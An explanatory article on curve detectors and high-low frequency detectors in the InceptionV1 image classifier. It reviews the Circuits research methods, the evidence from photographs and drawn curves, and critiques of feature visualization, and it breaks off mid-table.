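# Curve detectors and high-low frequency detectors in vision networks

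## Convolutional networks, InceptionV1 and the ways of studying one neuron

Curve detectors and high-low frequency detectors are two groups of artificial neurons in InceptionV1, a neural network that sorts photographs into categories. A curve detector responds to curved lines and edges at or near a particular orientation. A high-low frequency detector responds to fine texture on one side of its receptive field and coarse or smooth texture on the other. Nobody designed these detectors, which emerged as the network was trained to name objects.

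Researchers, most of them at OpenAI, described these neurons in 2020 and 2021 in the Circuits thread, a series of short articles in the online journal Distill. They planned to try to understand every neuron in a classic vision network of around 10,000 neurons, along with the connections between them.

### How a convolutional layer computes

An image enters the network as three grids of numbers, which give the brightness of each pixel in red, green and blue. A convolutional layer slides a small block of weights, called a filter, over its input. At each position it multiplies each weight by the number underneath, adds up the products and adds a constant, the bias. The total is the pre-activation. The ReLU (rectified linear unit) function then turns negative values into zero and leaves positive values unchanged, which gives the activation. A neuron "fires" when its activation is above zero.

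Take a filter three pixels wide and three high, with −1 down the left column, 0 down the middle and +1 down the right, and a bias of −4. Place it on a patch whose columns have brightness 1, 5 and 9. Each row contributes −1 + 0 + 9 = 8, the three rows together give 24, and the bias brings the pre-activation to 20. Two other patches show what ReLU does:

| Brightness of the three columns | Weighted sum | Pre-activation | Activation |
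|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 5, 9 (brighter to the right) | 24 | 20 | 20 |
| 5, 5, 5 (flat) | 0 | −4 | 0 |
| 9, 5, 1 (darker to the right) | −24 | −28 | 0 |

So this filter detects vertical edges whose bright side is on the right. The last two rows show why researchers often plot pre-activations. ReLU gives zero for both, although the flat patch came close to making the neuron fire and the reversed edge did not.

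In a real network each layer has many filters, and each filter spans all the outputs of the layer before. For neuron $k$ at position $(x,y)$ the activation is

$$a_k(x,y)=\max\Big(0,\; b_k+\sum_{c}\sum_{i,j} w_{k,c}(i,j)\,a_c(x+i,\,y+j)\Big)$$

where $c$ runs over the neurons of the previous layer, and $i$ and $j$ run over the positions inside the filter. A positive weight means that the earlier neuron excites the later one when it fires at that position, and a negative weight means that it inhibits it.

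Because the layer uses the same weights at every position in the image, each filter produces a map of activations, called a channel. The Circuits articles treat each channel as one neuron, a single function that the layer evaluates at every position.

A neuron's receptive field is the part of the image that can affect its activation at one position. With 3×3 filters, the receptive field is 3×3 pixels for a neuron in the first layer and 5×5 for one in the second. It grows faster when a layer skips positions or when the network pools, usually by keeping only the largest activation in each small neighbourhood. A neuron several layers deep can therefore respond to something as large as an arc or an eye, even though every filter is small.

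### InceptionV1 and its early layers

*Going Deeper with Convolutions* (Szegedy, Liu and colleagues, 2014) presented InceptionV1 as GoogLeNet. The network takes 224×224-pixel images, has 22 layers with weights, and set a new state of the art in that year's competition on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The classification task has 1,000 classes, some as similar as Siberian husky and Eskimo dog.

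Six layers matter for curve and high-low frequency detectors. The sizes below come from the published design, and the layer names come from the Circuits articles, which often shorten the last three names.

| Layer | Short name | Neurons | Grid of positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| conv2d0 | | 64 | 112×112 |
| conv2d1 | | 64 | 56×56 |
| conv2d2 | | 192 | 56×56 |
| mixed3a | 3a | 256 | 28×28 |
| mixed3b | 3b | 480 | 28×28 |
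| mixed4a | 4a | 512 | 14×14 |

A label such as 3b:379 means neuron 379 of mixed3b. Unlike the plain convolution above, a "mixed" layer runs 1×1, 3×3 and 5×5 filters side by side with a pooling branch and stacks all their outputs. To save computation, 1×1 filters reduce the number of channels from the previous layer before the 3×3 and 5×5 filters act.

An overview in the Distill thread sorts all 1,056 neurons of the first five layers into groups. In conv2d0, most neurons are either colour-contrast detectors or Gabor filters, which respond to an edge or a few light and dark stripes at one orientation. Both kinds are messier in InceptionV1 than in other networks, perhaps because the training methods of 2014 barely adjusted the earliest layers. Gabor filters tend to come in pairs whose weights are negatives of each other. Many conv2d1 neurons are excited by both members of such a pair, so they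 respond to an edge at a given orientation whichever side is dark, even if its position shifts slightly. Similar neurons in the visual cortex are called complex cells.

Simple shapes first appear in conv2d2. About a quarter of its neurons respond to lines, and others to tiny curves, corners and patches of texture. Mixed3a has neurons that respond to larger curves, small circles, triangles and an absence of colour, as well as the high-low frequency detectors. Mixed3b has the cleanest curve detectors, along with neurons for spirals, S-shapes, parted fur and the boundaries between objects, and a few that respond crudely to very small heads. By mixed4a, solid shapes replace abstract ones. Some neurons in that layer look like curve detectors but are easier to describe as detectors of particular objects.

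These groups are provisional. The researchers suspected that some reflect real divisions among the neurons and treated others as convenient categories, and they had inspected many neurons for only a few minutes each.

Many of the groups are families, which are sets of neurons in one layer that detect the same thing at different orientations. These families are equivariant to rotation. For example, if a layer has eight neurons for the same curve, spaced 45 degrees apart, rotating the image by 45 degrees moves the response from one neuron to the next without changing its overall strength. A neuron for circles is invariant instead, because its own response stays the same when the image rotates. High-low frequency detectors also form such a family. "Frequency" here means spatial frequency, which measures how rapidly brightness varies across an image. It is high in gravel or feathers and low in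 a clear sky or an out-of-focus background.

### Do neurons past the first layer mean anything?

The Gabor filters in the first layer are undisputed, because first-layer weights apply directly to pixels and can be viewed as small pictures. Weights in deeper layers can't be viewed this way, and as late as 2013 most visualisation stopped at the first layer, as Zeiler and Fergus (2013) observed in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*. To study deeper layers, they picked one activation, set all the others in its layer to zero, and ran the network's operations backwards to the pixels, which showed what structure in a photograph had caused the response. In a network they trained on 1.3 million ImageNet photographs, the second layer responded to corners and to combinations of edges and colours, the third to textures such as mesh, and the fourth to objects and parts such as dog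 faces and birds' legs. Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020), in *Curve Detectors*, cite figures in that paper as early hints of curve neurons.

Pictures like these fit the standard story of deep learning, in which each layer combines the features below it into more abstract ones. By 2020, sceptical papers had argued that networks rely mainly on texture, local structure or patterns too faint for people to see. Others argued that interpretable neurons matter less than uninterpretable ones, or that researchers had misread the interpretable neurons. In *Zoom In*, the opening essay of the Circuits thread, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) described both sides and added that they lacked some of the vocabulary needed to disagree precisely. For example, it is hard to say what distinguishes a dog detector from a detector of a texture that nearly always appears with dogs.

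Their own position consisted of three claims, which they called speculative:

- Features are the fundamental unit of a neural network, and people can study and understand them. A feature corresponds to a direction, meaning a weighted combination of the neurons in one layer. A single neuron is the simplest case.
- Weights connect features into circuits, which people can also study and understand.
- Analogous features and circuits form across different models and tasks. This is the universality claim.

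They stated the claims strongly on purpose, modeling them on Theodor Schwann's three claims about cells from 1839, two of which survive in modern biology while the third was badly wrong. Their evidence was uneven. For features, they offered a handful of worked cases and their own testimony from thousands of hours of looking at neurons. For universality, they admitted to having only anecdotes (similar neurons in several other networks), and they said circuits research could survive if that claim failed.

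Polysemantic neurons, which respond to several unrelated things, were a known problem for the features claim from the start. Neuron 4e:55 responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars, and Olah and colleagues could find no shared property that would explain this. Such neurons also make circuits harder to study. If a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five meanings, a single weight represents 25 possible connections, and researchers can't consider them separately. *Zoom In* attributed polysemantic neurons to superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has neurons. Defining a feature as a direction allowed for such cases, though the early articles mostly studied single neurons.

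Curve detectors were a sensible feature to argue about because they are only a small step beyond the widely accepted Gabor filters, and they are few enough layers deep that a person can trace every connection back to the pixels. Curves are also easy to draw. Cammarata and colleagues hoped either to persuade sceptics that at least this one feature exists or to find exactly where they disagreed. The question mattered because they thought a network might be completely reverse engineered if every neuron had a meaning and the connections formed meaningful circuits.

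### The tools and their blind spots

Olah and colleagues listed seven kinds of evidence that a neuron detects what it seems to detect. Three come from the weights: how earlier neurons build the neuron, how later neurons use it, and whether weights set by hand can do the same job. The other four come from the neuron's responses to images.

Feature visualization produces an image that makes a chosen neuron respond as strongly as possible. *Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017) describes the procedure, which starts from random noise, computes how a small change to each pixel would alter the neuron's activation, changes all the pixels in the direction that raises it, and repeats. Without constraints, this yields an image full of fine, meaningless patterns that still excite the neuron. Researchers therefore add constraints, such as a penalty on rapid pixel-to-pixel variation,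 or a small random shift of the image before each step so that only patterns that survive the shift can build up.

The method's main strength is that it shows what causes a neuron to fire. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021) argues that every pixel that differs from the starting noise does so because the change made the neuron fire more. But the result is one extreme image, which shows little about moderate responses or about a second kind of stimulus that excites the neuron less. Adding a term that rewards differences among a batch of images helps, though it can also introduce irrelevant details. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) notes that hand-designed constraints may also introduce their own biases. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) found that ordinary networks process these synthetic images along largely different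 paths from natural ones, so it is risky to treat a visualization alone as an explanation of how a network handles photographs.

Dataset examples are photographs, or crops of photographs, that activate a neuron, ideally sampled from weak responses as well as strong ones. They show how the neuron responds to the images the network has to classify, and they can reveal a second meaning that optimisation missed. One neuron in mixed4a shows how the two methods correct each other. Its plain feature visualization has eyes and downward curves, like the top of a dog's head. With the diversity term, some of the images have no eyes, which suggested that the neuron responds mostly to fur texture. The dataset examples broadly supported this, and included a spoon whose colour and texture resembled dog fur.

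Photographs may well help people predict a neuron's response better than synthetic images do. Borowski and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, asked people to make such predictions from example images. People were 82% accurate with synthetic images, where chance was 50%, and more accurate with natural images.

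Photographs alone cannot separate the cause of a response from whatever tends to accompany it. Zeiler and Fergus found a fifth-layer neuron whose top patches seemed to have nothing in common, until the backward projection showed that it was responding to the grass behind the objects. In early layers, a feature may also occupy only a tiny part of the picture. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025), which studied a newer type of network that handles images as a grid of patches, found that early features often fired in only a few patches, sometimes just one. Viewers could learn almost nothing from the whole photograph, a problem solved by showing only the active patches.

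Synthetic stimuli are images that the experimenter draws, such as an arc with a chosen radius, orientation and colour. They let the experimenter change one property while keeping everything else fixed, which photographs rarely allow. They can also cover cases that are rare in photographs, such as clean curves. But they test only what somebody thought to draw, so a neuron could pass every test with arcs and still respond to some texture that no one rendered.

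A tuning curve plots a neuron's activation against one such property, most often orientation. Neuroscientists have long used tuning curves to study living neurons. The stimuli can be drawings, or photographs that the experimenter rotates step by step. Plotting the curves for a whole family of neurons on the same axes shows whether its members respond to rotated versions of the same thing and whether any orientation is left uncovered, which no collection of top images can establish. However, a tuning curve covers only the property on its axis. A smooth peak at 90 degrees shows that the neuron prefers that orientation among the tested stimuli, but not whether it would respond just as strongly to a corner or a straight line.

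## How curve neurons respond to photographs

Mixed3b contains ten curve neurons, which respond to curves with a radius of around 60 pixels. Cammarata and colleagues ran their most laborious tests on one of them, 3b:379, and expected the main ideas to apply to the other nine.

*Curve Detectors* makes four separate claims about these neurons, because people who disagree about whether a neuron "detects curves" often have different claims in mind. It is fairly easy to show that a curve is reliably present when one of the neurons fires strongly, but the four claims go further.

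| Claim | What it asserts | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Causality | The neurons respond to curves, and not to something that merely accompanies curves | Feature visualization, and attribution on photographs |
| Generality | They respond to curves of many radii, whatever the colour, brightness or texture | Drawn curves |
| Purity | They have no meaningful second function | Photographs labelled by hand at all levels of activation, with attribution |
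| Family | Together they cover all orientations | Rotated photographs |

Photographs provide evidence about every claim except generality, which depends mostly on drawn stimuli. *Curve Circuits* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2021) later added evidence for purity from the weights.

### How often 3b:379 fires

Across ImageNet, the mean pre-activation of 3b:379 is about −200, and the neuron fires in about 11% of cases, mostly weakly. When probability is plotted on a logarithmic scale, the firing part of the distribution is close to a straight line. This means the distribution is approximately exponential there, with probability falling by roughly the same factor for each fixed increase in activation. It has no second peak at high activations, and so no natural cut-off between "curve" and "no curve".

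In crops sampled at random from the full range of 3b:379's activations, including negative pre-activations, the strongest activations came from curves that resemble the neuron's feature visualization. Weak positive activations came from curves with some defect, such as being too flat or slightly off in orientation. Activations near zero came mostly from straight lines and images without arcs, plus some curves about 45 degrees away from the preferred orientation. Curves further away than that produced the most negative values, so they inhibit the neuron more than images without curves do.

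### Finding the part of the image responsible

The response of neuron 3b:379 to an image crop is a single number, which doesn't show which part of the crop caused it. Many of the crops that excite the neuron most show clocks, so someone who saw only those crops might call it a clock detector.

Attribution splits a neuron's pre-activation into contributions from earlier neurons. The pre-activation is a weighted sum, so each contribution is the earlier neuron's activation times its weight. Suppose an early curve neuron in mixed3a has an activation of 50 and a weight of 2 to 3b:379, while a texture neuron has an activation of 200 and a weight of 0.1. The curve neuron contributes 100 and the texture neuron only 20, despite its higher activation. Researchers have proposed many attribution methods for deep networks, but they generally agree on this one for a single linear step.

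The step is not quite linear for curve neurons, which belong to the 5×5 branch of mixed3b. In this branch, 1×1 filters first reduce the number of channels, with a ReLU between them and the 5×5 filters. Olah and colleagues multiplied the two sets of weights together and acknowledged that this ignores the ReLU, so contributions calculated from the combined weights are approximate.

The contributions of mixed3a neurons to 3b:379 are hard to read as raw numbers, since 256 neurons at 25 filter positions give 6,400 of them. Cammarata and colleagues turned them into a picture by running feature visualization on all of mixed3a at once, with each neuron weighted by the absolute size of its contribution, so the picture includes what inhibited 3b:379 as well as what excited it. For photographs that activate 3b:379, these pictures show curves, which is the main evidence from real images that the neuron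 isn't responding to clocks as such.

### Sorting 800 images by hand

Cammarata then labelled more than 800 images without seeing how strongly each one had activated 3b:379. The sample contained a fixed number of images from every 100-unit range of activation, so rare strong activations were as well represented as common weak ones. He used four labels:

- **Curve:** the image has a curve at roughly the orientation of the feature visualization, and the curve crosses most of the image's width.
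- **Imperfect curve:** the curve is similar but has at least one significant defect, such as an angle that interrupts the arc.
- **Unrelated:** there is no curve.
- **Opposing curve:** the curve is more than 45 degrees away from the preferred orientation.

Activation separated the labels well, with curves highest, but many images labeled "unrelated" also made the neuron fire.

Some of these were probably labelling errors. After looking at hundreds of curves, Cammarata began to see afterimages and could no longer tell whether a faint curve was really in the picture. When the researchers made attribution pictures for the images labelled "unrelated", they found that many of these images contained subtle curves he had missed. They concluded that 3b:379 seems to be better than a person at finding curves in such cases.

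That conclusion is plausible but not certain. An attribution picture is made up of the mixed3a neurons with large weights to 3b:379, and many of those detect lines and smaller curves. If some texture activated these earlier neurons, the picture would probably show curves too. A second labeller who had not seen the attribution pictures would have been a better check.

### Weighting activations by size

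The labelled sample deliberately included far more strong activations than occur naturally. When the researchers weighted the labels by how often each activation level occurs, the results looked much worse for 3b:379. Strong activations became too rare to see on the plot, and the neuron fired weakly or not at all for most of the images that counted as curves.

Labelling errors can produce this result even when a detector works well. About 89% of cases do not activate 3b:379. If a labeller wrongly marked 1% of those as curves, the mistakes would make up 0.9% of all cases. Under an exponential distribution, only about 0.5% activate the neuron at more than three times its mean firing level, so the mistakes would outnumber the strong activations even if every strong activation came from a perfect curve. The researchers therefore did not report precision (the share of firings that are curves)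 or recall (the share of curves that make the neuron fire).

They also doubted that the cases should be weighted by frequency. A later neuron receives the activation multiplied by a weight, so an activation of 400 affects it four times as much as an activation of 100. They therefore weighted each activation $x$ by $x\,p(x)$, where $p(x)$ is its probability density. This product is the activation's contribution to the neuron's expected value, or average output.

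An exponential distribution shows how much difference this makes. If the activations above zero have mean $\mu$, their density is $p(x)=\frac{1}{\mu}e^{-x/\mu}$. The share of firings above $k$ times the mean is

$$\int_{k\mu}^{\infty} p(x)\,dx = e^{-k}$$

and the share of the expected value that comes from those firings is

$$\frac{1}{\mu}\int_{k\mu}^{\infty} x\,p(x)\,dx=(1+k)\,e^{-k}.$$

| Activation above | Share of firings | Share of expected value |
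|---|---|---|
| the mean | 37% | 74% |
| twice the mean | 14% | 41% |
| three times the mean | 5% | 20% |

The strongest 5% of neuron 3b:379's firings supply 20% of its output. Curves and imperfect curves together account for 55% of its expected value. Expected value may still understate the importance of strong activations, because the max pooling after mixed3b passes on only the largest value in each neighbourhood.

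### The other 45%

Cammarata and colleagues attribute the remaining 45% to labelling errors and to noisy images that make the neuron misfire. Part of it also comes from a mismatch between the labels and the purity claim. Under the purity claim, weak responses to edges and angles are a natural side effect of how the network detects curves, not a second function. But under the labelling rules, a straight edge is "unrelated" because it is not a curve. Some of the 45% is therefore compatible with purity even if every label is correct.

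Images without curves account for an estimated 45% of the neuron's output, but they could account for a much larger share of its firings. If the neuron's positive activations are exponentially distributed and all the non-curve images are at the weak end, those images are about 78% of the cases in which it fires. The estimate that curves make up 55% of the output is also sensitive to a small number of labels, because each labelled image from the weakest positive range represents far more ImageNet images than one from the strongest. The researchers did not say how much of the 45% would move to the curve categories if attribution were used to correct the labels.

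Feature visualization produces curves for these neurons every time, even with the diversity term. A second stimulus that excited them about as much as curves would probably have appeared, though a weaker one could have gone unnoticed. Olah and colleagues said that other stimuli may exist but are either rare or cause weaker activations. The labelled photographs support this claim well, but they don't rule out that another pattern causes some of the weak activations. Gorton (2024) later returned to these layers with sparse autoencoders, which are used to find features spread over several neurons.

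### Rotated photographs

To test whether curve neurons form a family, with each one detecting curves at a different orientation, the researchers rotated photographs that activate one of the neurons. As a photograph turned, that neuron's response faded and the neuron for the next orientation began to fire. Plotted together, the ten neurons' responses form a row of roughly bell-shaped bumps that cover all orientations between them.

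This result is good evidence that the ten neurons respond to rotated versions of the same thing. It does not show that the thing is a curve, because rotating a photograph also rotates its textures and straight edges. It also does not show that each neuron is a separate feature. *Structuring Sparsity* (2026) describes the individual neurons as a fractured view of one continuous representation of orientation.

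### Does feature visualization show what causes a neuron to fire?

Olah and colleagues wrote that feature visualization "establishes a causal link" between curves and these neurons. This is hard to dispute for the synthetic images themselves, since changing the pixels raised the activation and produced a curve. But the claim also implies that when 3b:379 fires in response to a photograph of a clock, the curved rim causes it to fire. A synthetic image is evidence for this only if the neuron responds to synthetic images and photographs in a similar way.

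Geirhos and colleagues showed that this assumption can fail by building networks in which it does. In one experiment they started with two units in the last layer of InceptionV1, one for feathers ($F$) and one for another class, such as donuts ($D$). They added a small classifier $E$ that outputs 1 for photographs and 0 for the synthetic images produced during feature visualization, and connected the three as follows:

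$$B=\max(0,\,D-kE),\qquad C=\max(0,\,F+kE-k),\qquad A=B+C$$

Here $k$ is a constant at least as large as either activation. For a photograph, $E=1$, so $B$ is zero and $A$ equals $F$. For a synthetic image, $E=0$, so $C$ is zero and $A$ equals $D$. The new unit $A$ responds to feathers in photographs, but its feature visualization is a donut. Making this change to the whole last layer lowered the network's accuracy on ImageNet only from 69.1% to 68.7%.

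Their other method needs no classifier. Optimised images usually activate a unit far more than any photograph does, so they added filters that stay inactive until the activation exceeds the range that photographs produce. In one layer of ResNet-50, another image classifier, this made all 512 feature visualizations nearly identical without changing the accuracy.

These experiments prove that a visualization can be completely misleading, but they require tampering with the network, and nobody tampered with the curve neurons. A more relevant experiment by Geirhos and colleagues used an unmodified InceptionV1. They chose ten classes at random, made ten visualizations of the output unit for each, and compared the activations these caused in every layer with those caused by photographs of the same class. They scaled the similarity so that two photographs of the same class would score 1 and photographs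 of different classes would score 0. A visualization of a cat scored close to 0 in roughly the first two thirds of the network, which means its activations were about as similar to those for a photograph of a cat as the activations for a photograph of a pizza would be. Scores for the visualizations rose only in the last third.

The synthetic images are unusual, but that alone doesn't seem to explain the result. Through most of the network, photographs from a dataset that shares no classes with ImageNet still resembled other photographs of their own class much more than the visualizations resembled ImageNet photographs.

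This finding does not carry over directly to 3b:379. Geirhos and colleagues tested only last-layer units, because each of those has a known class it should respond to. The network can process an image optimised for such a unit differently from a photograph through all of its layers, whereas only a few layers separate 3b:379 from the pixels. The equivalent test would compare its feature visualization with photographs that strongly activate it, in the layers from conv2d0 to mixed3a. Attribution partly answers this by showing that photographs excite 3b:379 through curve-related neurons in mixed3a. However, the attribution pictures are themselves feature visualizations, so the neuron contributions they represent are safer evidence than how the pictures look.

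Geirhos and colleagues also have a mathematical argument that does apply to curve neurons. They proved that if you know only where a function reaches its maximum and minimum, and its values there, no method of predicting its other values is guaranteed to do better than always guessing the midpoint between those two values. This holds for neural networks in general. For any function, there is another with the same extremes for which the prediction is wrong by at least half the range. Even knowing that the function never decreases as its inputs grow would not help.

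This is a worst-case result that leaves open how often training produces such functions. It also assumes that the extremes are the only information available. Cammarata and colleagues had already raised much the same worry, that a neuron might behave quite differently at moderate activations, and partly for that reason they sampled photographs from the whole range. The theorem is a strong objection to a causal claim that relies on feature visualization alone, but a weaker one to the full study of 3b:379.

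Some evidence suggests that simpler units are less affected. Geirhos and colleagues measured how sharply the direction of optimisation changed in its first steps for 84 units of InceptionV1. People found units easier to interpret when the direction changed less (rank correlation −0.36). The researchers called this result preliminary, and a second measure of simplicity showed no such relationship.

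### Tests with people, and later methods

If feature visualizations show what causes a unit to activate, they should help people predict how covering part of a photograph changes the unit's activation. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues tested this on InceptionV1 in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (2021). Participants saw two copies of a photograph, each with a 90×90-pixel square covered, and chose the copy that activated a unit more. They were right 68% of the time with nine feature visualizations as a guide, 66–67% with natural photographs or other kinds of example, and 60% with no guide. Always choosing the copy that hid less of the main object was right 63% of the time.

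The synthetic images helped a little but had no clear advantage over photographs, which contradicts the idea that they are specially suited to showing causes. The test was also harder than the earlier one by Borowski and colleagues, where people only had to tell a strongly activating photograph from a weakly activating one. But the result also provides little evidence about 3b:379, because the tested units came from the 3×3 and pooling branches, while the mixed3b curve neurons are in the 5×5 branch. Performance also varied a lot between units, and a neuron with a simple, recognisable shape may well be among the easier ones.

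Newer methods try to keep synthetic images closer to photographs. *VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) takes photographs that activate a neuron, records the distribution of activations they produce in selected layers, and optimises an image to match it instead of maximising the neuron's activation. Activity that matters for the neuron gets more weight. ResNet-50 assigned 99.9% of these images to the intended class, compared with 21% of images made by the standard method. In a study, 58 participants also rated the VITAL images as closer to the photographs that activate the same neuron.

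This reduces the gap that Geirhos and colleagues identified, but it also weakens the original argument for causality. A pixel may now be in the image because the reference photographs had something similar, rather than because it made the neuron fire more, so features that merely accompany the cause can reappear. Weighting by relevance is meant to prevent this, but how well it works depends on the attribution method used to calculate relevance.

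Two studies suggest that the gap between synthetic and natural images is widespread. *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2* (2026) applied feature visualisation to a model that predicts responses in the brain, where researchers already know what some regions respond to. For a region that responds to faces, the predicted response to the optimised image was about four times as strong as to a photograph of a face. The method can find the right kind of stimulus and still greatly exaggerate it. In *Nearly Blank Images, High Semantic Similarity* (2026), sparse edits to a white canvas were enough for an image encoder to score it as highly similar to a target, although people could see no resemblance. Blending the edited images with real ones suggested that the encoder reaches the same output in two different ways.

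Neither study examined curve neurons. Visualizations of these neurons do look like the photographs that excite them. This resemblance, which can only be checked with photographs, is the best reason to trust the visualizations. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using feature visualization to form hypotheses, not to confirm them, and always alongside other methods. By that standard, the synthetic curves are a good reason to suspect that 3b:379 detects curves, but the causal claim must rest on attribution, drawn stimuli and the weights.

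## How curve neurons respond to drawn curves, layer by layer

As the photographs were rotated, the response passed from one of mixed3b's ten curve neurons to the next. In the Circuits thread, a plot of the whole family's responses on the same axes is called a joint tuning curve.

A tuning curve for 3b:379 alone would have been much weaker evidence. If its response fades as a picture of a clock turns, the network might simply handle tilted clocks poorly. But if a neighbouring neuron starts to fire at the same time, the network is still detecting the curve. Olah and colleagues thanked the neuroscientist Brian Wandell for pressing them in 2019 on tuning curves and the importance of families of neurons.

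*Identifying and interpreting tuning dimensions in deep networks* (2020) describes orientation as a "tuning dimension" (a property of the stimulus that changes a neuron's activation) of curve neurons in several layers of InceptionV1. It also points out that researchers found this dimension by hand. They had to guess that orientation mattered before they could test it, and they had to draw the curves themselves to test radius and colour as well.

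### Drawn arcs

The drawn curves varied mainly in orientation and curvature. Curvature is one divided by the radius, so a straight line has a curvature of zero and a tight bend has a high curvature. Using an approach borrowed from experiments on curve-sensitive cells in animal brains, the researchers measured each neuron's response to a grid of arcs covering many combinations of orientation and curvature. They plotted the responses as a heatmap, with orientation running across and the straightest arcs at the top.

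Very simple drawings raised a curve neuron's activation to as much as 24 standard deviations above its average for photographs. The most effective drawings were arcs with about the same orientation and curvature as the neuron's feature visualization.

This might seem to put the drawings far outside anything that photographs produce, which is the problem Geirhos and colleagues found with feature visualizations. However, 24 standard deviations is less extreme for a neuron that is usually silent than it would be under a normal distribution. Suppose 3b:379 fires in 11% of cases, with exponentially distributed activations of mean $\mu$, and has an activation of zero otherwise. Its overall mean is then $0.11\mu$ and its standard deviation is

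$$\mu\sqrt{2(0.11)-0.11^2}\approx 0.46\mu$$

A response 24 standard deviations above the mean is about $11\mu$, and the share of cases above that level is $0.11\,e^{-11}$, or around one in 550,000. Mixed3b has 784 positions per image, so a response this strong would occur about once in 700 photographs. This rough estimate assumes that the exponential pattern continues that far and that the standard deviation refers to activations after ReLU. If it refers to pre-activations, which vary more, such responses are probably rarer.

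### Why the response maps are triangular

The strong responses form a triangle on the heatmap. Nearly straight arcs excite a neuron only in a narrow range of orientations, and this range widens as the arcs tighten.

The reason is that a tight arc contains more orientations than a gentle one of the same length. At each point, an arc runs in the direction of its tangent, the straight line that just touches it there. The tangent turns as you move along the arc, and the total angle it turns through is

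$$\text{angle swept (in radians)}=\frac{\text{length}}{\text{radius}}$$

Take two arcs that are each 60 pixels long:

| Radius | Angle swept | Furthest rotation that still leaves some part horizontal |
|---|---|---|
| 120 pixels | 0.5 radians, or 29° | about 14° either way |
| 30 pixels | 2 radians, or 115° | about 57° either way |

A hypothetical neuron that fires whenever part of an upward-bulging arc is horizontal would fire over a wider range of orientations for a tight arc than for a gentle one of the same length. If both arcs start with their midpoints horizontal, the gentle arc can rotate only 14 degrees before the neuron stops firing, while the tight one can rotate 57 degrees. The angle an arc sweeps is its length times its curvature, so the range grows in proportion to curvature. On a plot of orientation against curvature, this range forms a triangle with its tip at zero curvature,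 where the arc is a straight line. A full circle contains every orientation, so rotating it makes no difference.

A real neuron needs more than one point of the arc to match. Only about 16 pixels of the tight arc run within 15 degrees of horizontal, while the whole gentle arc does when its midpoint is horizontal. The tight arc can therefore excite the neuron at more orientations, but with less matching curve at each one. This may partly explain why the neurons respond best to a moderate radius, even though they tolerate a wide range.

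Straight edges are in effect curves with an infinite radius, and curve neurons respond partially to those in a narrow band of orientations. However, Olah and colleagues report that neither straight lines nor sharp corners make the neurons fire strongly.

### From sharp angles to smooth arcs

Since these neurons also respond to edges, they might detect any shape with suitably oriented parts, not just curves. Nobody can draw every possible shape, so the researchers tested angles. An angle turns from one direction to another, as an arc does, but all at once at the corner.

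If the neurons respond to matching tangents, the heatmap for angles should look different. An arc that turns through 60 degrees contains every tangent between −30 and +30 degrees, while a corner that turns through 60 degrees has only two straight arms, at −30 and +30 degrees. A neuron should therefore respond when either arm has the right orientation, but much less in between. As the corner becomes flatter, the two orientations that produce a strong response should move closer together and finally meet.

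The maps for angles contained two lines of activation, each where one arm of the angle was aligned with the tangent of the neuron's preferred curve. Responses were strongest where the lines met, at the angles that most resembled the preferred curve. Weaker responses appeared on one side of the map, where one arm was still aligned with the tangent but the other arm, which inhibits the neuron, pointed outwards from the curve instead of inwards.

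The researchers then drew a series of shapes between the two extremes, each with a slightly rounder corner than the last. The peak response increased at every step, and the space between the two lines gradually filled in to form the triangle seen with arcs.

This series is better evidence than the arcs alone that the neurons respond to roundness itself. A neuron that responded only to the orientation of straight pieces would not be expected to respond more strongly to the rounder shapes. But the experiment compares arcs with only one alternative.

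### Colour, brightness and fill

Photographs had suggested that curve neurons respond to curves regardless of lighting and colour. The researchers tested this directly with drawings, changing the colour of an arc or filling in an outline. These changes had little effect on the responses, and Olah and colleagues found that the neurons also behaved as expected against different backgrounds.

Olah and colleagues say that curve neurons respond somewhat better when the two sides of the curve differ in colour, and the feature visualizations show bright, opposite hues on the two sides. This is compatible with the drawn tests if the particular colours make little difference but a colour change across the boundary helps. Such a preference would make sense for photographs, where an object's outline often separates two colours.

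Together with the wide tolerance for radius, these results support the generality claim.

### Small changes with large effects

The triangles have thin streaks, which the researchers called wisps, where the activation changes abruptly between neighbouring drawings. A barely visible change in orientation or curvature can shift a neuron's activation by several standard deviations.

The researchers concluded that curve detectors are fragile, and said the same problem affects other families, including the Gabor-like neurons of conv2d1. They expected worse cases to exist because their drawings varied only two properties, while an image has a separate value for every pixel and colour, which allows far more small, damaging changes. Inputs altered in this way to mislead a network are called adversarial examples. The researchers proposed looking for ones that target single early neurons, because a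 person could follow the effect through the whole circuit.

Some of the fragility may come from how the network samples an image. The first layer evaluates its filters at every second pixel in each direction, so a thin line that moves by one pixel can line up with the filters quite differently. This may be more noticeable in clean drawings with hard edges than in photographs. If so, the wisps are still a weakness of the network, but they are less informative about how it detects curves in particular.

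A neuron can detect curves in general and still respond quite differently to two arcs that look identical to a person. A later layer that depended on one curve neuron at one position would inherit these errors.

### One plot for a whole family

Heatmaps are too bulky for comparing families of neurons across layers, so the researchers introduced the radial tuning curve. It plots orientation as the angle around a circle and a neuron's response as distance from the centre. If a neuron responds to a narrow range of orientations, its curve looks like a single petal.

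*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* describes a simple way to plot how a feature responds to curves at different orientations. You draw images filled with curves of various orientations and curvatures, and record the feature's strongest activation in each image. Then, for each orientation, you take the highest value among the images with that orientation and plot it at that angle.

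Taking the maximum makes the plot compact but hides a lot, including the wisps. If one arc at 90 degrees excites a neuron strongly and a slightly flatter one barely does, the plot shows only the strong response. These plots are therefore good for finding which orientations a neuron can respond to, but poor for judging how reliably it does so.

Gorton (2024) later repeated the drawn-curve tests in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, measuring responses in standard deviations to show how unusual such strong responses are. Gorton also found that the PyTorch version of InceptionV1 in Lucent, a software library, differed slightly from the original in a step that rescales the activations. These differences significantly changed the network's behaviour, so Gorton corrected them before running the experiments.

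### Curve neurons in four layers

InceptionV1 has curve neurons in four consecutive layers, of which mixed3b is the third:

| Layer | Curve neurons | Response to drawn curves |
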